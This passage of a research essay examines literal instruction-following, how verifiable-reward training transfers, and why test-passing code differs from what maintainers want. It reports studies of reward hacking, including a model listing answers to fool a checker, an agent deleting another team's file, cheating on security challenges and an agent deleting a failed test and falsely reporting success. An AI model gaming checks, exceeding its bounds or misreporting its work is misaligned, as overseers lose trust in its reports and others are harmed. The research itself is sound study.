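By July, the Claude Code team had cut its system prompt by 80% for the newest models, Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Thariq Shihipar told Willison that the team had been over-constraining Claude, and that its prompts now contain "fewer hard constraints, more context, and fewer instructions overall". He said that removing examples had also helped, because the model was more creative than the examples it was imitating, and that a standing prohibition can confuse Claude when a user later asks for something that conflicts with it.

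Wu gave an example with the same fault as the malware reminder. The system prompt had told Claude to always verify changes to a user interface, which is good advice for most changes but makes little sense for a quick fix to one line of text. The team replaced the rule with an explanation that tests of the underlying server often can't show what the user will experience, so Claude should run the app after larger changes. Wu conceded that the new wording was still imperfect, because "large" is vague and small changes may need testing too.

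The new instruction is harder to check than the old one. A program can check whether Claude ran the app after every change, but someone has to judge whether a change was large enough to need it. The team accepted this because it trusts its best models to make that judgement. Older models still get the full system prompt rather than the shorter one.

Wu also said that Anthropic works to align Claude with users' intent even when they express it vaguely, and that "we teach Claude to make good assumptions". This is one of the few public statements about how Anthropic's training bears on intent, and it suggests that the aim isn't literal reading. She didn't describe the method. Her statement is also hard to reconcile with the documentation for Opus 4.8, unless making a good assumption about how to do a task differs from inferring a request for another task. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*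 also lists literal reading among the ways Sonnet 5 differs from Sonnet 4.6, so it hadn't disappeared from the Claude line.

OpenAI addressed the same problem in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The revised Spec is based on faithfulness to human intent, but it still gives instructions a special place because they are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value.

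The word "ordinarily" allows for other evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part of the Spec explains how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants. Such inferences have limits. A user can ask the model to argue for a particular view, for instance, but the model shouldn't adopt that view merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it.

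*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a long passage from the Spec that warns about two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", in situations that people didn't foresee. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. If a user seems likely to regret sending an angry email, the model can say so, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision.

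The same approach applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI. A model that followed it could infer that a malware reminder with a missing condition probably wasn't meant to stop all editing. It could then make the edit, or explain the conflict and ask for clarification. The Spec's firm safety boundaries would still apply if the file turned out to be malware.

Mowshowitz welcomed the discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions but considered the new Spec close to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases. For literal reading, the hard cases are those in which it is reasonable to follow either the wording or the apparent purpose.

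Publishing a standard also does not guarantee that models follow it. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The company says it is exploring new training methods to teach the values behind the rules and will share results later.

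## From checkable answers to open-ended questions

Developers use verifiable rewards most widely in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a model's answer with the correct one or run its code. A stub like "Practice makes perfect" gets no reward there, because the model has to solve the problem. The training may also teach habits, such as planning an answer and checking it for mistakes, that could help with other work, like explaining vaccines to a six-year-old.

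### Mathematics and other questions with answer keys

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not improved in other areas. The training method was the best predictor of whether gains carried over. They did so more often in models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) than in those trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), whatever the model's size or family.

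Those models differed in many ways, so the team also trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one with RL, rewarding correct final answers. They trained the other two with SFT on correct solutions from a larger model, one with a thinking stage and one without.

| Test | Base | SFT, with thinking | SFT, without thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
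| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (hard constraints) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL on mathematics raised every score, while SFT lowered the model's IFEval score by about 27 points. But the RL model gained only 0.8 points on IFEval, or about four prompts, so learning mathematics left its instruction following almost unchanged.

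Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

transfer index = average relative gain on the other tests ÷ average relative gain in mathematics

The RL model's index is 29% on the last four tests in the table, which the paper calls non-reasoning tasks. Nearly all of that comes from CoQA, where a rise from 10.0 to 28.2 is a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5%. When a 14-billion-parameter model scores only 10% on questions about a passage it has been given, the cause is probably the form of its answers rather than poor comprehension. The SFT models' scores of 2–3% on HaluEval, far below chance on a yes-or-no test, suggest a similar problem. Some of the apparent transfer, both positive and negative, therefore probably reflects answer format.

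The team's explanation is that RL changes a model less than SFT does. The RL model's word probabilities stayed closer to the base model's, which fits the idea that RLVR mostly makes responses a model could already write more likely. The measurements of internal representations support the explanation less well. On the non-reasoning tasks, the RL model's representations shifted almost as much on average (36.9) as those of the SFT model with thinking (38.2), yet the RL model's average score was 53.2 and the SFT model's was 21.1.

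In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found less transfer. They compared 18 open models, each with the model it was trained from, on 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose 2.9 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell 3.2 points elsewhere. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own domain, and the changes elsewhere ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

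For a cleaner test, they trained three copies of a 1.5B reasoning model, each on 40,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, code, or knowledge-based subjects. Overall, no copy improved significantly outside its own domain. Training on mathematics helped with code, but training on either lowered accuracy on questions about law, medicine and finance. As the mathematics training went on, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar domains widened, then levelled off.

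Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between tasks with similar reasoning patterns. That doesn't easily explain why the third copy improved at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge-based questions. (Dash and colleagues' checklist training had also brought small gains in mathematics.) *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) lists many cases of successful transfer but also reports that RLVR's gains collapsed on unfamiliar problems in a synthetic setting.

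The two teams' results may differ largely because they started with different models. Huan and colleagues began with a base model, which could still gain a lot from learning how to answer a question. Hu and colleagues' 1.5B model had already learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Hu and colleagues also gave the mathematics training to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had no such preparation. It gained 1.4 points outside mathematics, while the 1.5B model lost 1.8.

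Neither study tests open-ended work. Even the legal and medical benchmarks have answer keys, so they measure whether reasoning carries over to another subject, not whether a model writes a better explanation or a more useful plan.

### Requests without an answer key

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used LLM judges to grade models on ordinary chat requests and creative writing. They found that models trained to think about mathematics did poorly on both, though the scores they report for Qwen2.5-7B and its relatives are more mixed. WildBench scores range from −100 to 100 and the others from 0 to 100.

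| Model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −65.8 | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, the base model after RL on mathematics | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with ordinary instruction training | 22.2 | 37.1 | 49.8 |
| The base model after RL on chat requests, with thinking | 22.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

The mathematics-trained model is far better at chat than the base model. It is much worse than the ordinary instruction-tuned model on WildBench, slightly worse on AlpacaEval and slightly better at creative writing. Much of the gain over the base model probably comes from learning to give a complete answer and stop, as with CoQA. Another team trained SimpleRL-Zoo, so differences in prompting may also affect the scores.

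Thinking helped with open-ended requests when the training rewarded good answers to them. Bhaskar and colleagues trained models to think before answering, using about 7,500 real requests and a reward model that scored the answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks after this training, compared with 35.8 after the same training without thinking. Mixing chat and mathematics prompts in equal numbers improved both abilities. Developers can therefore train on open-ended requests directly instead of relying on transfer from mathematics, provided they have some way to score the answers.

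### Separating the thinking from the answer

A thinking model's answers could improve because the model thinks better or because it writes better. Li, Pang and Yu (2026) separated these two effects in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, using a method called Cross-Generation. One model thinks about a question, and a second model receives that thinking as if it were its own and writes the final answer. If a small model answers much better after reading a large model's thinking, the thinking must have been valuable.

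They tried this with Qwen3 models of different sizes, on hard mathematics problems and on the general requests in AlpacaEval 2.

| Thinking from | Answer from | Mathematics, % correct | AlpacaEval 2, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.7B | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| 8B | 1.7B | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| 1.7B | 8B | 66.0 | 61.2 |
| 8B | 8B | 83.5 | 67.7 |

In mathematics, giving the small model the larger model's thinking raised its score by 15.5 points, while using the larger model only for the answer gained nothing. On general requests, better thinking added 10.6 points and a better answering model added 15.2. The paper concludes that thinking contributes less on general questions and that models need explicit training on them.

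The experiment doesn't directly support the paper's title, because it compares small models with large ones, not a model before and after RLVR. The contrast also has a simpler cause. By the end of its thinking about a mathematics problem, a model has usually written down the solution, so the second model only has to copy it, whereas a second model given a plan for explaining vaccines still has to write the explanation. The 10.6-point gain from thinking alone is also substantial.

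In mathematics, the researchers combined thinking from the old model, before RLVR, with answers from the new model, after RLVR, and vice versa. Training raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 55.0% to 64.2%. The new model's thinking with the old model's answers scored 62.6%, which the researchers take as evidence that thinking drove the improvement. But the old model's thinking with the new model's answers scored almost the same, 62.5%. Repeating the swap on general questions would most directly test whether RLVR improves thinking on them.

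### Shortcuts in direct training, and START

An alternative is to train directly on general questions, as Li, Pang and Yu did with GRPO, using the reward model ArmoRM to score the answers. They then repeated the swap. For Qwen3-1.7B on ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists, training raised the average reward from 0.1842 to 0.2182. Combining the trained model's thinking with the original model's answers gave 0.1849, while the reverse gave 0.2148. Training had therefore improved the score almost entirely by changing how the model wrote its answers. They call this "thinking stagnation".

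They attribute the stagnation to a shortcut that general questions offer. A model can rarely get more mathematics problems right without better reasoning, but it can make an explanation more appealing to a reward model by changing its wording or layout. Training then favours those changes because they raise the reward more reliably than a new way of planning does. The stagnation was weaker in two models from other families, where new thinking alone produced roughly a quarter of the total gain in one and nearly half in the other.

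The reward model may have made the shortcut worse. The trained model's answers beat the original's in 100% of comparisons on ExpertQA, which looks more like a stylistic habit that the grader always rewards than an improvement on every question. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained a thinking Llama model with ArmoRM instead of their usual reward model, it averaged 14.8 on the chat benchmarks rather than 35.4. A weak grader could therefore explain some of the stagnation.

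To close off the shortcut, Li, Pang and Yu train the thinking first. Their method, Separated Thinking And Response Training (START), has two phases:

1. The model thinks and answers as usual, and the reward model scores the answer. The update applies only to the tokens in the thinking. In the formula for the update, each token's contribution gets a multiplier of 1 if it belongs to the thinking and 0 if it belongs to the answer.
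2. Once the thinking has improved, ordinary training resumes on all the tokens.

On ExpertQA, answers from the START model beat those from ordinary GRPO 59% of the time. When the original model wrote the answers, those based on START's thinking beat those based on GRPO's 68% of the time. START's final reward was only slightly higher, at 0.2201 against 0.2182. START also won 61–65% of comparisons with another algorithm and another dataset.

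The first phase doesn't isolate the thinking as completely as the paper suggests. The same weights produce the thinking and the answers, so an update to the thinking can change the answers too. After that phase, new thinking with old answers raised the reward by 0.0046, and old thinking with new answers raised it by 0.0055.

The finding most relevant to unstated intent is that the START model's thinking identified the user's needs in 90% of cases, compared with 55% after ordinary GRPO. In one example, the thinking included a guess that the question came from a student. For the vaccine request, such a model's thinking might mention that a child will be listening and that the explanation should suit the night before an injection. These percentages cover only the thinking, so they don't show whether the responses met the user's needs.

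### Better at mathematics, worse at following instructions

Training on correct answers can also make models worse at following constraints that the user explicitly stated. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built the MathIF benchmark from 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three hard constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Of the 23 reasoning models tested, the best met all the constraints on only 50.7% of prompts.

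They then trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. The effect was clearest in the general-purpose 7B model.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | All constraints met | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6 |
| SFT | 7.9% | 23.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.6% | 32.8 |
| RL only | 10.5% | 28.4 |
| RL with a small reward for format | 14.5% | 24.8 |

RL alone doubled the mathematics score but cut the number of prompts with every constraint met from 67 to 44. Adding a format reward of 0.1 for marking off the thinking correctly recovered most of that loss but lowered the mathematics score somewhat. In the other three models, RL alone lowered compliance by only two to eight prompts, which could be chance.

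Longer thinking seems to make models follow constraints less often. When Fu and colleagues made a model keep thinking by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop, it met fewer constraints on the same problems, so problem difficulty can't explain the drop. Repeating the constraint at the end of the thinking raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, though its mathematics accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently follow many of the constraints it had been breaking, but they had stopped influencing it by the time it wrote the answer.

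This also helps reconcile MathIF with the flat IFEval score in Huan and colleagues' RL experiment. IFEval prompts are mostly short writing tasks, while MathIF requires the model to keep following a constraint through a long calculation. Thinking isn't harmful in itself, since it generally protected Yoon and colleagues' models, whose reward depended on the constraints. Fu and colleagues' models lost no reward in training when they forgot constraints.

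Later work found related problems. In *ReasonIF* (2025), fewer than 25% of open models' reasoning traces complied with instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to use. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite problem, that conventional instruction fine-tuning lowered reasoning scores by 6–7%. Its own method, which states explicitly how the constraints relate to each other and does not retrain the model, improved compliance without harming reasoning. *ImpRIF* (2026) instead trains models to reason about the logical dependencies among constraints, and reports that stronger reasoning of this kind is associated with better instruction following. The conflict between reasoning and instruction following therefore seems to come from what the training rewards, not from a basic incompatibility between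 the two.

### From coloured shapes to natural pictures

Some of the best evidence for transfer comes from image generation. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts such as "three red circles to the left of two blue squares". A program finds the coloured regions in each picture, classifies their shapes, and checks their number and position. It gives partial credit, so a circle that is almost far enough to the left scores higher than one on the wrong side.

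After the model trained on 100,000 simple tasks, its accuracy on the team's benchmark of shape prompts rose from 2.8% to 28.3%, and it improved even on scenes more complex than any in training. Training on harder scenes raised accuracy to 46.6%.

The trained model also improved on prompts about real objects. On GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain what the prompt describes, its score rose from 0.616 to 0.729, while a model trained on prompts that named real objects reached 0.688. Its accuracy at drawing written words rose from 0.476 to 0.587, although its training scenes contained only shapes. When people compared pictures from 160 natural prompts, they preferred the trained model's to the original's 71.6% of the time.

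Training on shapes taught skills that natural prompts also need. Most of the GenEval gain came from placing objects correctly and drawing the right number of them, and a model that can put three circles to the left of two squares can use the same skill for cups and plates. Learning to obey a limit on repeated words, by contrast, does little to help a model explain vaccines.

The reward also covered nearly everything the prompt asked for. A text verifier usually doesn't check whether the response fulfills the request, but here a blank canvas fails because the shapes are missing, and a cluttered one fails because every task forbids objects that the prompt didn't mention. A further penalty keeps the model from scoring well by satisfying one easy constraint and neglecting the others.

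Finally, every task had a solution, because the team's program first generated a random scene and then wrote the prompt from some of the constraints that were true of it. Most of the constraints in Zeng and colleagues' training data had a similar origin. Li, Han and colleagues didn't test these features one at a time, so it's uncertain which matter most.

Qualities that the program didn't check sometimes got worse. The trained model drew a vase as a flat shape without shading, and its scores fell slightly on two of ten outside measures, both of which measured how attractive the pictures were. Adding the shape tasks to training on real objects avoided this. It improved scores on all ten measures compared with training on real objects alone, and people preferred the resulting pictures 58.6% of the time.

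### Is there a barrier?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Verifiability is a matter of degree, since it includes agreement on what a good solution is, checks that are fast and use few resources, low noise, and the ability to rank solutions by quality. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner points out that a question can have a definite answer and still be hard to verify. For example, chemists might need to run an experiment to find out whether a reaction works.

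*A Bear Case*, a set of forecasts, presents a stronger version of the sceptical view. It predicts that RL won't meaningfully generalise beyond domains with easy verification, and that AI feedback and longer thinking might help, but only by a fixed amount.

Progress on hard-to-verify work may be faster than it looks, according to *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a forum post whose author asked 12 models to reproduce an AI safety experiment. Nearly every attempt until GPT-5 fell short of complete success, but scores against 14 requirements had been improving since GPT-3.5. The author also argues that the task would have looked unsuitable for verifiable rewards in 2023, because the attempts were too poor for any check to tell the better ones from the worse. The post shows that pass-or-fail judgements can hide progress, but it covers only one coding task, for which somebody could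 write the requirements. It doesn't establish that training on checkable tasks caused the progress.

In an informal online discussion, one participant guessed that improving a model on a hard-to-verify task by training it on a nearby easy-to-verify one would most likely take 3 to 10 times as many samples as training on the hard-to-verify task directly. By this guess, if 1,000 graded comparisons of proofs made a model better at judging which of two proofs is clearer, matching that improvement would take 3,000 to 10,000 olympiad problems. Another participant guessed that less than 10% of the improvement on verified tasks spills over to others. If improvement were proportional to the number of samples, the first guess would imply a spillover of 10–33%, so the two guesses are not far apart.

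Both figures are untested guesses, and the first participant acknowledged that the ratio would change because of diminishing returns. A ratio also assumes that enough indirect training can match training on the task itself. That may hold for placing objects in pictures, but in Hu and colleagues' experiment, mathematics training lowered accuracy on legal and medical questions. When transfer is negative, adding more mathematics problems cannot replace direct training.

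## Code that passes the tests and code that people would accept

A model that finds the correct answer to a mathematics problem has mostly done what the user wanted, but a program can produce the right output and still be something its owners don't want to keep. A software test sets a hard constraint on the code. The intent behind the code is that of the maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide whether to merge each proposed change (a patch, or "pull request"). Researchers can therefore ask whether a project would accept a patch that passes every test.

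*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, describes one such patch. The JavaScript library stdlib-js needed a function that extracts part of a text without cutting an emoji in half. The built-in function can split a family emoji, for example, because it is several characters joined together. The maintainers' 26 tests cover empty texts, negative positions, Hindi, Chinese and emoji with different skin tones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a function that passed them all, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version.

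METR still considered the patch unfit to merge. The library already had a function for counting emoji and other characters correctly, but the agent wrote its own. It also added redundant type checks, wrote too few tests, and left problems in the documentation and formatting. Anyone who later changes how the library counts characters will have to find and change the second copy too. Tests of the function's output can't detect the duplication because both versions currently give the same output.

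### METR's two comparisons

METR gave the agent 18 issues from stdlib-js and Hypothesis, a Python testing library. Maintainers had spent 20 minutes to four hours on each, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent never saw the maintainers' tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

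Eleven of the 15 patches had failed the tests, so only the other four are evidence of a gap between tests and intent.

| Problem | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting or typing | 3 | 8 |
| Other code quality | 2 | 7 |

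The problems outside the core function were about as common in the patches that passed the tests as in those that failed. With so few patches, this is only weak evidence that passing the tests is a poor guide to the rest of the work. The passing patches still had some value, since METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one mergeable, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole job.

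METR (2026) ran a larger comparison with real maintainers, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source projects. As Epoch AI explains, the model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and the benchmark runs two sets of tests on the model's patch. One set checks that the patch fixes the issue, and the other checks that it hasn't broken anything else.

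Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 of the issues, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They weren't told which patches were which. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as a measure of how noisy the reviews were and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

Averaged over the five models, about 56% of the patches passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 21%. Dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68 corrects it to about 31%, which is about 25 points below the pass rate (METR's more exact figure is 24.2). Even after this correction, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed.

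The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but the gap would still be about 18 points at one end of that range and 30 at the other. The rejections of human patches are harder to interpret. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the disagreements were probably over finishing touches. The intent that tests stand in for varies somewhat between maintainers and from day to day.

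METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents because missing tests had been a problem in all four passing patches in 2025. But each agent had a single attempt, which put it at a disadvantage to human contributors, who usually revise their work after a review.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the issue properly, it broke other code, or its code was low-quality, for example because it ignored the project's standards. How often they gave each reason varied by model.

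| Model | Test-passing patches reviewed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more accepted, but also more that didn't really fix the issue |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Few more accepted; many issues moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mostly better code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than Anthropic's models |

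Acceptance rose along with test scores, but it seems to have risen 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly. METR calls this weak evidence, and the estimate depends heavily on GPT-5. If the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference is 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap appears to have narrowed. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence on whether it is widening or narrowing, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

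Tests can also reject code that a maintainer would accept. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict, because they were written to validate one particular change and not every valid solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed some patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

### Finding a rule or listing the answers

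The agents in METR's 2025 study couldn't tailor their code to tests they hadn't seen. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) examines a task where a model can satisfy the checker without solving the problem. Each problem describes trains and their cars and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to find a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

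A simple checker applies the model's answer to the trains and checks whether it gives the right directions. A list such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" passes this check, but it doesn't follow the prompt, which calls for a rule that captures the pattern in the trains' attributes.

To separate the two, Helff and colleagues check each answer twice. For the second check, they rename every train and car but leave colours, lengths and other attributes the same.

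| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Pass | Pass |
| Train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west | Pass | Fail |

An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes only with the original names. Some shortcuts were harder to spot by eye. In one, GPT-5 wrote a list of individual cars in the form of a rule ("a train goes east if it has this car, or this car, or this car").

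The test has 1,000 problems, from basic to hard. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | RLVR in training | Hard problems solved | Shortcuts in 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumed | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumed | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumed | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 3% | 368 |
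| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 0% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumed not | 1% | 0 |

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in the eight models they list as having no RLVR, and they conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with it. Their table supports a weaker claim. OpenAI hasn't published its training recipes, so they had to presume which of its models had RLVR. Only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid logic programs, so those models had fewer chances to be recorded taking a shortcut. One small model, GPT-5 nano, produced nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts.

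Two of the three OLMo models, whose training recipes are public, took no shortcuts even though they were trained with RLVR. One of these was OLMo-3 32B. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, took 13 shortcuts. This suggests that more training may lead to more shortcuts, but 13 is only 1.3% of the problems.

Difficulty also mattered. About 70% of the shortcuts GPT-5 mini took at high effort were on the hardest quarter of the problems, and it took none at low effort. Extra thinking helped it both solve more problems and find the loophole. GPT-4o failed nearly all the hard problems but never used a list as a shortcut, so difficulty alone doesn't produce shortcuts.

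Helff and colleagues' training experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7B OLMo-3 model, one rewarded by the simple checker and the other by the checker with new names. For the first copy, the scores from the two checkers rose together until about step 250 and then split. By step 500, the simple checker was scoring it about 3.5 points higher, out of 10, than the other checker. For the second copy, the two scores stayed together throughout. The experiment had one run of each kind on one type of puzzle, but the checker was the only difference between the runs.

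The better checker was still an ordinary program, and it prevented this shortcut without a judge because it checked something closer to what the task asked for. A model could still pass under both sets of names without finding the pattern, by describing each eastbound train by its attributes ("it has a short red car and a long blue one, or ..."). A limit on the length of the rule might catch that.

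Developers can also look for such loopholes before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means attacking it with varied inputs. It warns that a verifier that runs only the visible tests, or treats printed output as proof of success, can reward incorrect code.

### Agents differ widely

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published measurements of how often current agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports, for 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for models that aren't on the tracker's front page.

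| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is large (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but it can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself.

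Cheating here includes fooling a test, tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared, and it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This is close to literal compliance, because the agent did free up space.

Capable models therefore cheat at very different rates, even within one company. Verifiable rewards are so common that all these models were very likely trained on some, and if so, such training needn't make a model cheat often. The laboratories don't publish their training recipes, so outsiders can't tell why some models cheat less. OpenAI may have used verifiers with fewer loopholes, penalised cheating during training, or relied less on checks of this kind. A model might also cheat less because it recognises that it is being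 tested.

Cheating rates depend on the test as well as the model, and rates from other tests don't consistently match these. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took one, and the highest rate was 13.9%, for a DeepSeek-R1 model. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks.

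### Missing skill, missing information or a learned preference

A patch can pass its tests and still disappoint the maintainer because the model lacks the skill to do better, lacks information about what the maintainer wants, or has learned in training to favour whatever passes. More capable models should make up for missing skill, and clearer instructions should make up for missing information. A learned preference for passing tests would persist even in a capable model with clear instructions.

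Missing skill explains some of METR's rejections, particularly the patches that didn't fix the issue. For example, the Hypothesis library needed to support a new kind of type, and a maintainer had said it should work much like a similar one already in the code. The agent didn't follow that approach far enough. Its version ignored settings that users had registered themselves, and it failed two tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's better code quality also suggests that some of the gap closes as models improve. But METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining quality problems, which would make skill a smaller part of the explanation.

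In another stdlib-js task, the agent had to write a function that runs a piece of code on every element of a list, but the issue didn't specify what the function should return. The agent's function returned the list and the human's returned nothing. The tests don't check the return value, and METR couldn't tell from the instructions which was right. OpenAI makes a similar point about benchmarks built from real projects, where maintainers and contributors often settled the details in long discussions. An agent with one attempt and no reviewer can't ask about those details.

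Missing information can't explain all of these problems, though. METR told the agent in its 2025 prompt to run any formatting checks the project had, but three of the four passing patches still had formatting or typing problems. The agent could also see the projects' documentation standards in the surrounding code. One way to measure the effect of missing information would be to give agents a maintainer's written standards and one round of feedback, then count how many fewer patches are rejected.

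In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested how much instructions reduce cheating. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the models cheated in 33.0% of cases, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions. With explicit warnings, the rate fell to 8.5%. Some of the models may not have known that searching was against the rules.

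But the strictest prompt also warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Even a model optimizing only for passing would then have a reason to stop, so the drop in cheating doesn't settle whether the models had lacked information. The remaining cheating is more informative, because eight models still cheated their way to a pass under that prompt after being told exactly what was forbidden.

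How a prompt describes success can also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Some may have read the instruction as permission, because passing the tests was the only stated standard.

The best evidence for a learned preference is Helff and colleagues' pair of training runs, because the same model learned to list answers under one checker but not the other. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also separates preference from skill. After training on examples of exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B could each find about 35% of a new set when prompted to look for them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the cases and Qwen fewer than 5%, so GPT-OSS was much more inclined to cheat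 despite having the same ability.

Something similar happens in real work, though less often. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format. It noted the deletion in its reasoning but told the user that the tests had been converted. The agent had the relevant information, so neither ignorance nor a lack of coding skill explains the false report.

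A reward based on tests ignores documentation, so training can neglect it without teaching the model to exploit the tests. That could explain the patches rejected in METR's study. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of issues, using the same agent software, yet the maintainers found GPT-5's code much weaker in quality. Something other than success on tests must explain the gap, but without the training recipes, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether it was a reward for quality, different training data or something else.

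## Whether learning to game a check changes other behaviour

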